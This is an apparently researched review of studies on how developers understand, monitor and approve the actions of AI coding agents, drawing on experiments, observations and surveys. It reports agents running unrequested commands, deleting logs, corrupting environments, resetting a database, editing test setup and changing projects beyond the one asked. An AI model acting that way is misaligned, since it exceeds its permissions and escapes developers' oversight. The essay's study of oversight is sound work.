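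Participants who relied heavily on the chat needed more time per error. This was true of those who took more of their final program from the chat and of those who copied more of the task description into their prompts, and those who did both had an additional slowdown. Here too, people chose how to use the tool, so less engaged participants may have copied more and searched less carefully.

These results are hard to apply to large systems because each task required only one method, a short named block of code. One program removed the last line break from a text, another turned a percentage into a grade, and the third calculated an invoice. A person can read such a method in a couple of minutes, and most of what they need to understand it fits on the screen.

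In a large system, the difficulty is often how the parts affect each other. Finding every place that reads a login token's lifetime, for example, could take hours. Fifty methods form 1,225 pairs that could interact, so the time needed to understand them may grow much faster than the number of methods. Simply multiplying the results by 50 may therefore underestimate the checking. It would suggest that the chat saves more than eight hours of writing and adds only 25 minutes of checking. However, most developers on a large system did not write most of it, so writing one more method by hand may give them only a small advantage. The experiment doesn't rule out either possibility.

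The tool was also a chat, not an agent. It ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials. Participants who gave it only the description had to notice that something was wrong and help fix it. An agent could have run the tests and corrected its own mistakes while the participant did something else. Participants would probably then have understood the code less well than they did with the chat, but Oertel and colleagues did not test this.

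The last two experiments also help interpret the self-ratings in the study by Chen and colleagues. Among Balepur's students, those who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the quiz, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. In the error hunt, each additional point on a five-point self-rating was associated with about 20% less time per error. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated their self-written and chat-generated code the same. Self-ratings therefore provide some information about understanding, but they are too coarse to show how large a gap is.

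### Libraries and existing codebases

Developers may also need to understand the tools their code uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 people who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Most were freelance or professional developers. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. For the tasks, half of them had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions.

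The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74), or about 15% of the available points (the paper gives 17%). The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

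Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two others had it write the code, then asked questions to check their understanding, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the benefit of asking questions is more a promising idea to test than a finding.

The quiz covered the library's concepts rather than each person's own program, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the trial as a test of whether AI made people less likely to understand the code they had just written. Someone could learn how Trio works without understanding their own code, or the reverse. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than the chat did, because people have to think to write a good question for a chat assistant, but they did not test this.

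Their early trials also show that it is difficult to keep a comparison group from using AI. In the first trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot partly to avoid this problem.

Two other experiments used existing codebases and found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar sports application of about 3,800 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they took about half as long on the first part of the task and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests instead of 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the codebase without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). One student passed nine tests with Copilot but got no points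 on the questions about what would happen if certain code were removed.

All the students used Copilot second, when they already knew the application. That should have raised their scores, which may have masked a loss of understanding from using Copilot. But the students were more than an hour into the session by the second quiz, and tiredness could have lowered their scores. With 15 students, whose scores typically varied by about three points out of 15, the study could also have missed a real change of about one point.

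Alakmeh and colleagues asked 21 students to add a registration feature to a larger application of almost 250 files, using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The students then added a login feature with no outside help. After each task, they sketched the system's architecture and answered detailed questions about the code. Oertel and colleagues summarise the study as finding no major difference in comprehension between students who had used AI and those who had not.

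Alakmeh and colleagues argue that this average obscures differences between three types of developer. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers made their own plan and relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers did well with AI, struggled without it and understood little. The types are plausible, but the researchers derived them from the same 21 people whose understanding they then compared, and defined them partly by how well people coped. Weaker students may also have relied on AI because they were already struggling. A new study would have to sort people by how they use AI before measuring their understanding.

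These null results conflict less with the other results than they seem to. A study that compares two separate groups needs about 26 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.8. Balepur and colleagues had 27 per group, and Shen and Tamkin had 26. Alakmeh and colleagues had about ten, so their study would have been more likely to miss such an effect than to detect it. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, so the true loss could be smaller than 0.8.

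The studies also asked about different things. The largest losses were on questions about code that the AI had written or that the participant had just learned to use. The studies that found no clear loss asked mostly about an existing system that no participant had written.

### How far the results reach

In the experiments, people fairly consistently understood code less well when an AI had written more of it, at least on small tasks and soon afterwards. Only Balepur and colleagues used both an objective measure and a comparison group to show this for a coding agent. It is less clear how much this loss of understanding matters to professional developers.

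Most of the participants were students, and all were working on unfamiliar code. A professional who has maintained a system for years can fit an agent's change into what they already know. But experience may not prevent the loss of understanding, since Shen and Tamkin found lower average scores with AI even among people who had been programming for seven years or more.

The participants also had little reason to try to understand the code. Shen and Tamkin told their participants to work as fast as they could, and neither Balepur's students nor Oertel's participants knew that their understanding would be tested. These studies therefore measure what people come to understand incidentally while finishing a task. Oertel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who handed part of a task to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test, but the harm almost disappeared when people knew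 about the test in advance. Developers who expect to maintain an agent's code might likewise read it more carefully. But deadlines and quick fixes that nobody expects to see again are also common in real work.

Newer models now outperform all of those used in these experiments. Chen and colleagues' agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and most of the other experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-32B. The scores for correct solutions are therefore out of date, and a current agent would probably finish most of these tasks without help.

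The effect of better models on understanding is harder to predict. They may write clearer code and explain it better, but mistakes seem to be one way people learn. Shen and Tamkin credited errors with the better debugging scores of the group without AI. Five of Oertel's participants said their own mistakes had shown them where to look, and one of Chen's students said Copilot's bad code helped them understand the changes. A developer whose agent gets everything right the first time has fewer reasons to look inside the code. Understanding might then fall as models improve, though developers would also need it less often.

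None of these experiments tested whether people knew what an agent had done along the way, such as resetting a database.

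## Observation of what developers read and check while an agent works

A quiz after a session can show that a developer doesn't understand the code, but not what they were looking at while the agent wrote it. Several groups of researchers have therefore watched developers at work and noted when they opened a file, read the agent's output or tried out the program.

### From the code to the running app

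Between May and September 2026, Schutz and colleagues recorded 11 students with programming experience in two 20-minute sessions each. In one session, the student used GitHub's Copilot Chat, which proposed changes for the student to apply. In the other, they used the Cursor agent, which edited the files itself. Each student worked once on their own project and once on an unfamiliar web application for speedgolf, and the researchers randomly assigned which tool went with which project.

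The researchers divided each session into cycles. A cycle covers what a student looked at between writing one prompt and the next, which could be the AI's output, the code, the running app or some combination. If a student asks for a bigger shadow on the page, looks at the running app and then types another request, that cycle contains only the app. The researchers analysed the 187 cycles in which the student looked at one or more of the three.

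| | Copilot Chat | Cursor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles in which students read code, unfamiliar project | 62% | 34% |
| Cycles in which students read code, own project | 73% | 29% |
| Cycles in which students viewed the running app, both projects | 47% | 83% |
| Next step after reading the AI's output: the code | 76% | 32% |
| Next step after reading the AI's output: the app | 8% | 50% |

With Copilot Chat, the most common path (26% of cycles) went from the prompt to the AI's output and then to the code. For example, a student might ask for code for a shopping cart page, read the suggestion, and open the file where it belongs. With the agent, the most common path (28%) went straight from the prompt to the app. The student described a change, waited, and tried it out without reading the agent's output or the code.

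The students' prompts also focused more on the app when they used the agent. On the unfamiliar project, 72% of prompts to the agent were about the app, such as "the save & exit button is not working," compared with 28% of prompts to Copilot Chat. On students' own projects, the figures were 90% and 33%. In Pennington's terms, students using the agent worked mainly with a model of what the program does.

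Part of the gap arises because students using Copilot Chat often had to open a file to insert the suggested code, and the researchers counted navigating files as reading code. The Copilot Chat figures therefore include some time spent finding where to make a change. Students using an agent didn't need to open files for this purpose, and they opened the code in only about a third of cycles. The difference between the tools was statistically significant despite the small number of students (p = 0.006).

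These percentages don't measure how much of the code students read. A glance counts the same as five minutes of study, and a student could ignore the code for three cycles and then read all the changes together. But students tended to ask the agent for larger changes, so each cycle without reading could leave more code unread.

### What the brain recordings can support

The students also wore a headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Schutz and colleagues estimated mental effort from the strength of two kinds of brain wave, theta waves at the front of the head and alpha waves further back:

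load = ln(theta/alpha ratio while working ÷ theta/alpha ratio at rest)

On students' own projects, the median load was 0.94 with the agent and 0.67 with Copilot Chat, meaning the ratio was about 2.6 and 2.0 times its resting level. On the unfamiliar project, the medians were 0.49 and 0.25, or about 1.6 and 1.3 times the resting level. A second measure, which compares the two sides of the front of the brain, stayed near neutral with the agent. The researchers concluded that the agent did not reduce mental effort and that students became indifferent to the outcome, even on their own projects.

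The recordings are too limited to support such a broad conclusion. Two sessions produced no usable signal, leaving only three people in the group with the highest load, who used the agent on their own project. Each student used only one tool on each type of project, so these comparisons are also between different people. The researchers reported the brain measures but did not test the differences statistically.

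The meaning of the theta/alpha ratio is also unclear. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), 60 students in Italy and Denmark did one programming task with ChatGPT and another without AI. The ratio was lower with ChatGPT, but only in the first task, and the researchers took the lower ratio as a sign that students were less engaged. This study compared a chatbot with no AI, while Schutz and colleagues compared an agent with a chatbot, so the two results don't contradict each other. But if a low ratio can mean less engagement, a high one might mean more engagement and not just harder work. Schutz and colleagues did not measure whether the students understood the code, and neither interpretation of the ratio shows whether they did.

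### What professionals read

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers at a company in the Philippines use Cline, an open-source agent, to produce a script. The script had to find the Excel file containing a "dashboard" sheet and copy data into a new workbook. The engineers' experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years.

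The four engineers paid most attention during planning. Three checked the files in the folder before starting and then read the agent's plan closely, while the fourth skimmed the conversation. As the agent carried out the plan, text filled the screen and two of the engineers looked around the room. At the end, they judged the Excel file and left the code as it was. The most experienced engineer, whose remark appears in the paper's title, noticed inconsistencies and kept prompting the agent until the output was right.

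In a survey immediately afterwards, none of the four participants could say how many functions the script contained. More seriously, only two could explain what the first function did. The study illustrates how attention can fade, but with four participants and no comparison group, it can't show how often this happens.

Developers watched the agent far more in *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 Microsoft developers using the Cursor agent on 33 open issues. These were unresolved bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects to which the developers had already contributed. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts. When the agent had changed code, they reviewed the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time.

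The figure of 84% probably overstates how closely the developers were watching, because the researchers put following the agent's steps and waiting for it to finish in the same category. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of 19 experienced developers working on their own projects, treats monitoring, waiting and reviewing as separate stages of supervision. Even people who try to monitor an agent may get little from it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 daily users of agents, some of them designers and researchers. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the record of the agent's steps illegible, and 11 of the 12 said they switched to other work while waiting.

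Kumar's participants were unenthusiastic about the agent's explanations. Several complained that they were too long, and one overlooked a link in an explanation and then searched the web for the same page. Participants preferred to look at the code changes directly, and in a questionnaire they ranked detailed explanations of those changes as the least important of the tool's features.

The diff could not show developers everything the agent did. The agent ran commands after 10% of the prompts that had not asked for any. In one session, it ran new tests while the developer was reading a test log, which deleted the log. Another developer had to abandon an issue because a long series of commands had corrupted the project's working environment.

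In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers working on tasks they chose. Nine were working within their expertise and carefully reviewed everything the agent changed. Three, including one building a login system, were doing unfamiliar work and checked what the program did, without necessarily reading the code. All three still monitored the agent's decisions, and two refused to let it install packages. The thirteenth developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the system.

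In Huang's study, developers read the code when they were able to judge it. Schutz's students read it no more often on their own projects than on an unfamiliar one. There are several possible reasons for the difference. The students had 20 minutes and nothing at stake, whereas five of Huang's participants were working on production software. Huang's participants also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. Developers may also read less when the code is usually right, and the default model for the students' agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which is much more capable than the models available to Kumar's and Huang's participants.

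### Ways of working that went with success

Kumar's participants resolved 16 of the 33 issues. The success rate was 55% after the researchers excluded four issues that participants dropped for outside reasons, such as doubting that the issue was valid. Some participants gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others split it into smaller tasks and checked each result before continuing.

| Way of working | Issues resolved |
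|---|---|
| Splitting the issue into smaller tasks | 83% |
| Giving the agent the whole issue at once | 38% |
| Giving the agent expert knowledge of the project | 64% |
| Giving it no expert knowledge | 29% |
| Writing or editing some code by hand | 79% |
| Writing no code by hand | 33% |
| Testing or debugging by hand | 53% |
| No testing or debugging by hand | 60% |

Splitting up an issue lets a developer catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. It also takes more work, with an average of 11 prompts per issue compared with 7 when the issue wasn't split. Developers who split issues up were also more likely to read the existing code.

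But participants chose how to work, so the table doesn't show that these methods caused the success. Someone who can divide an issue into sensible steps probably understands it already. In 10 of the 14 issues where participants wrote code by hand, they only edited what the agent had written, so they may have done this partly because they were already close to a solution. Issue difficulty could also have affected the comparison, though not necessarily in favour of splitting. One participant handed over whole issues when they were self-contained and gave more guidance when they involved several parts of the code.

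The researchers counted an issue as resolved if the participant was satisfied with the fix, which may explain why they found no benefit from testing. A developer who tests a fix may discover a fault and end the session dissatisfied, while one who doesn't test may be satisfied with the same faulty code. The results therefore don't show whether testing led to better software.

The success rates are out of date. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, and most participants had never used a coding agent. A current agent could resolve more of these issues in one attempt, which would probably narrow the gap between the two approaches. It could also leave the developer with a large finished change they had no part in shaping.

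### A fault that shows in the app and one that doesn't

Suppose the developer in the login example skips the diff and opens the application. They try to log in with one of their test accounts and can't, because the agent has emptied the database, which the diff doesn't show. They create a new account, log in, click around for five minutes and find nothing else wrong. The application still logs users out an hour early, but five minutes of use can't reveal that. If they had read the diff, the odd edit to the sample token might have made them suspicious.

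Checking the running app instead of the code therefore makes sense for some faults but is worse for others. The app is better evidence for the position of a button or the size of a shadow, because the developer can see the result directly. Kumar's participants resolved all five bugs that concerned only the user interface but just five of the 13 other bugs. Developers risk assuming that a program is correct because it runs. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of what practitioners write about building software mainly by prompting, calls this habit "run-and-see validation."

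*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find faults that automatic checks miss. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent fault, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

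Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to calculate a customer's bill from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance that should have been zero and wasn't. The researchers traced how far participants got with each of the silent faults:

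| Step | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without a targeted check. The largest drop came between the first two steps. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five tasks they had evidence of the fault in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

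This suggests that developers can find hidden faults by checking an app's behaviour if they know what to try. In the login example, a developer could set the application's clock forward by seven and a half hours and see whether they were still logged in. To think of this test, they would need to know that a login should last eight hours and suspect that it might not. They could learn the intended duration from a written requirement and become suspicious after seeing the odd edit in the diff. Reading the code is therefore useful even for developers who mainly test the app, because it helps them decide what to test.

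Programming skill seems to help as well. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The tasks were much simpler than real development, with one function each and no application to explore. Participants had little at stake, which could have made them less careful than at work. But the agent went wrong in four of the six tasks, which gave them more reason for suspicion than a good current agent would.

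Some developers can explain an agent's work without opening many files. Qiao and colleagues observed ten developers, four of whom passed most of the tests and explained their solution well. These four spent 1.5% of the session viewing source code and about a quarter of it watching the agent, and they checked the running app more than the others did. They may still have seen a good deal of code, because the time counted as watching the agent included viewing edits that appeared while it worked. The developer who passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution spent 12% of the session watching the agent. That developer asked the agent to check its own work in 30% of prompts and said afterwards, "I didn't really look at any files." With so few people, this is only weak evidence that following the work can partly replace reading the finished code.

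Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that people become less watchful after an agent succeeds, as theories of automation predict. When a silent fault came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and some faults were much harder to find than others, so the true drop may be far smaller. However, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

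## What developers say in interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys can cover months of ordinary work, while researchers who watch a developer see only a session or two, often on a task the researchers chose. Developers can also explain why they check some things and skip others. But their answers depend on how well they remember their habits and how honestly they describe them.

### Oversight before, during and after a task

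In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers who used agents at work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers' answers covered four forms of oversight.

Control in advance means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another considered the project's instruction file the most important thing to maintain. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

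In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent starts. Developers drafted plans with the agent, split the work into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the core of the code themselves. One developer learned not to leave everything to the agent after it made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then made a different one in another part a few hours later. Judging how much to spell out was the hard part, since details that are obvious to a developer may not be obvious to an agent.

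These developers rarely monitored agents live by following the action log or reasoning trace and stepping in when something went wrong. Most never deliberately read the reasoning trace. They noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's code after it was written. How much they reviewed depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because developers hadn't written the code themselves. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. They also had to review the code again after each correction, in case the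 agent had changed something else.

In the login example, a rule against resetting the database would have saved the test accounts, and a plan that mentioned the reset might have too. Live monitoring would have saved them only if the developer had reacted within about a second. Later review would have been too late to save the accounts but in time to correct the token code. Developers who rely mostly on later review are therefore better protected against bad code than against harmful actions.

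The division into four forms partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers may have monitored so little because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. In a survey a year later, Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. But 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and a developer can stop an agent occasionally without watching it most of the time.

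### Shortcuts in review

The developers in the 2025 interviews had more to review than they could read closely, so they took shortcuts. The most common-sense one was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer said test results are easier to review than code. Another thought people could ignore the source code completely if they took full responsibility for the test cases and made sure the specification captured everything the product's designers wanted.

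Several of them recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests. It also depends on who controls the tests, because an agent can often write or edit them, as the agent did with the test's setup in the login example.

Some developers judged the agent's plan instead of its work, assuming the agent had followed the plan. Others skimmed, checking the names of new methods or reading the agent's summary of its changes. One of Salerno's interviewees said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test whether it worked and ship it.

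The most worrying shortcut was trusting the agent more in unfamiliar areas. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit." Someone new to a language can notice code that looks odd, but may miss mistakes in code that looks normal. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the answers matched. This check is useful unless both agents tend to make the same mistake.

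Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is reasonable for a prototype or a small change with good tests. But developers checked least effectively in unfamiliar areas, where they were also least likely to notice a fault by chance.

### Claims to understand what agents do

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly about what agents do on a developer's machine. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood agents' behaviour, 24.3% said they partly understood it, and 0.9% said they didn't understand it at all. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described partial or no understanding.

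The interviews may have let people qualify their answers more. One interviewee understood the agent's output and whatever else they could observe, but not what happened "under the hood." In a survey, the same person might reasonably have chosen either "full" or "partial" understanding.

The survey respondents also had doubts. Of the 115, 62.6% had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Because 73.0% and 62.6% add up to more than 100%, some people must have given both answers:

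84 with full understanding + 72 with doubts − 115 respondents = 41

At least 41 people, more than a third of the sample, therefore claimed full understanding and had also doubted an agent's account of its actions. Both can be true, because someone who understands agents well knows that their reports can be wrong. One respondent described having such doubts despite understanding the technical setup. But "full understanding" must then mean knowing how agents generally behave rather than what a particular agent did in a particular session. A developer could know that agents sometimes reset databases without knowing that one had just done so.

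About 74% of respondents reviewed the changes themselves to work out what an agent had done, 67% checked a record of its steps, such as the reasoning trace or logs, and 39% used another tool or agent. But 42.1% of the 107 people who answered the later questions said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. One interviewee said that following the reasoning too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone benefiting from it.

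The 107 respondents also described how they dealt with permission prompts, and could choose more than one answer:

| Habit | Share |
|---|---|
| Read prompts carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim prompts | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the prompt | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
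| Take more care with unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

In answer to another question, 75 people (70.1%) said they paid close attention to permissions. Only 51 said they read prompts carefully, so at least 24 of the 75 reported paying close attention but not reading carefully. They may have meant that they looked for signs of danger and read closely only when they found one.

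Reading commands carefully only when they look risky is a sensible way to save time if the danger is easy to see. A command that deletes a folder usually looks risky, but a database reset may run from a script with a harmless-sounding name, and a developer who reads this way could miss it.

A third of respondents had become less careful, which fits the prediction about habituation. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, though the approval rate doesn't measure how closely users read them.

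Almost 62% of respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let one run commands with administrator rights. Unless a setting enforces these limits, developers can keep to them only if they notice the requests that would break them.

Even developers who answer permission prompts carefully can't be sure what the agent will do next. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked for a change to one project, but the agent changed other projects too. Another refused several requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had set.

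### Careful code review without careful action approval

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers who read an agent's code closely also read its permission prompts closely. In August and September 2026, they surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily, about both habits.

The survey listed seven types of action, including reading secrets such as passwords, running destructive commands, and changing the settings of a live system. Respondents said how often they approved each type without close review. The researchers counted everyone who answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type.

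| | Often approve at least one type without close review | Do not | Share who do | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all generated code | 64 | 41 | 61% | 1.56 |
| Other developers | 65 | 32 | 67% | 2.03 |

The odds are the number of people who have the habit divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

odds ratio = (64 ÷ 41) / (65 ÷ 32) = 0.77

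The odds of having the habit were 23% lower for careful code reviewers than for other developers. The percentage with the habit differed by only 6 points between the two groups, and this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.383).

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42. If 67% is the true share among the other developers, the share among careful reviewers could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The survey therefore doesn't show that the two habits are unrelated, and careful code reviewers might be considerably more careful about actions than other developers on average. Still, 64 of the 105 careful reviewers said they aren't careful about actions.

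The 61% figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because it includes people who are careless about only one type of action, such as someone who approves every web request but examines every deletion. The shares for single types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. They also didn't ask about allowlists, which let a developer approve certain commands permanently, so some respondents may have seen prompts only for the remaining actions.

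Still, 21% is high for secrets, because even careful code review would not reveal that an agent had read a password file.

Developers who inspected diffs were an exception. They were less likely to approve four types of action without close review: reading secrets, accessing private data, changing live systems or their configuration, and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. That could apply to a changed configuration file, but a diff doesn't show which secrets an agent is about to read. A simpler explanation is that people who inspect diffs tend to inspect other things too. This was also one of many comparisons, and only 6 of the 76 links the researchers tested between review practices and approvals were statistically significant.

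Few developers make up for quick approvals by examining the actions later. Only 20% said they logged or audited what agents did, compared with 63% who required approval or warnings before risky actions. In Salerno's survey, a higher share, 67%, checked reasoning traces, logs or other records. But that question covered traces as well as logs, and glancing at a trace during a session is much less work than keeping a record and going through it. In the same survey, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, which suggests that many developers would like a better record than they have.

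### Why knowing about incidents may not make people careful

Wu and colleagues also asked developers whether they knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, such as an agent writing a password directly into the code. Of the 147 who knew of any, 103 (70%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 20 of the 46 (43%) who reported none.

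The habit was about 1.6 times as common among people who knew of incidents (70% compared with 43%), which means their odds of having it were about three times as high. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio is 1.46 to 6.38, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Hearing about an incident seems unlikely to make people less careful. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also become more relaxed about prompts. When the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for where they had recruited them, the odds ratio fell only to 2.76. Those adjustments are fairly crude, however, because two people who both use agents daily may give them very different work.

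Approving actions freely could also lead developers to become aware of incidents, because those who do it probably have more accidents of their own. Developers answered all the survey questions at one time, so the survey can't show which came first.

Some developers may have decided that prompts are a poor safeguard and started watching the agent instead. In the survey, 57% said they watched agents' output and intervened when needed. This could work well when an agent misunderstands the task, the most common reason for intervening (65%). It is less suitable for stopping a destructive command, because the developer may see the command only after it has run. Fewer developers (34%) said they intervened because an agent was about to run something risky or destructive.

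Finally, some people tend to say yes to whatever a survey asks, and would report both more incidents and more quick approvals. Excluding the 12 respondents who gave the same answer for all seven types of action didn't change the result, but a weaker tendency would be harder to detect. The safest conclusion is that awareness of the risks doesn't reliably lead to careful approval. The 65 developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types.

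### Understanding the actions and understanding the code

Developers sound much less confident when asked about code. The VentureBeat article *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering leaders, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

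Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Yet 82% said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 56% reported this level of review without being very confident in their understanding.

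CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in showing that human reviewers can't keep up, but Wu and colleagues found similar difficulties. Half of their respondents agreed that they sometimes approved generated code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. CodeRabbit's sponsorship is therefore more a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages than to doubt that the problem exists.

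In Salerno's survey, 73% of respondents claimed to fully understand how agents behave. The 26% figure is about the code agents produce. A developer can understand one without the other, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

The questions also set different standards. Salerno's respondents judged whether their understanding was full, partial or absent. The LeadDev respondents compared how well they understood AI-generated and human-written changes, and the 26% includes only those who were very confident. A developer who understands most of an AI-generated change but slightly more of a typical colleague's change would not belong in the 26%. The comparison doesn't measure how much anyone understands, because someone who skims all code could say that they understand both kinds equally well.

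The respondents also differed. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about agents they used themselves, whereas LeadDev asked a group that included engineering leaders about code review. Reviewers often have only the pull request, and only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

For these reasons, the two figures can't show that developers understand agents' actions better than they understand the agents' code. To compare the two kinds of understanding, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same session and check their answers against the action log and the code.

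### What would make developers grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy and sorted 175 written answers into four categories. An answer could belong to more than one category.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable: gets the work right, checks it and remembers the project | 66% |
| Observable: shows what it does and why, and asks instead of guessing | 35% |
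| Bounded: stays within permissions and other limits | 34% |
| Reversible: lets the developer undo or contain mistakes | 19% |

Reliability was the most common request, but 59% of the answers mentioned at least one of the other three. One developer wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log." Another wanted to decide exactly what an agent could read, change, delete or deploy, to avoid supervising every action.

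The wording of the question affected the answers. When the researchers asked for the one thing developers most wanted to fix or add, 60% of the 97 answers concerned reliability and only 13% concerned observability. Observability's share was low partly because the question asked for a single change. Developers may also care more about observability when they are thinking about handing over control than when they are annoyed by an agent's mistakes.

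These answers suggest that poor understanding is one reason developers limit agents' autonomy, but probably not the main one. Poor understanding is hard to separate from concerns about reliability, though, because a developer who can't see what an agent did also can't easily tell how reliable it is. The respondents were all current users, so their answers don't show what would persuade someone who avoids agents altogether.

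Developers also differed in how much autonomy they already allowed agents. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities, such as testing and planning, for only 2.1%. The activity may still matter to individual developers. One may trust an agent with tests but not documentation, and another may do the opposite. These preferences would cancel out in the average for each activity and become part of the 70.3% of the variation that neither factor explained.

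Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Both may partly reflect the same relaxed attitude. The researchers found no significant link between autonomy and the reported use of safeguards, which is worrying because developers who leave an agent alone would benefit most from limits that work without their attention.

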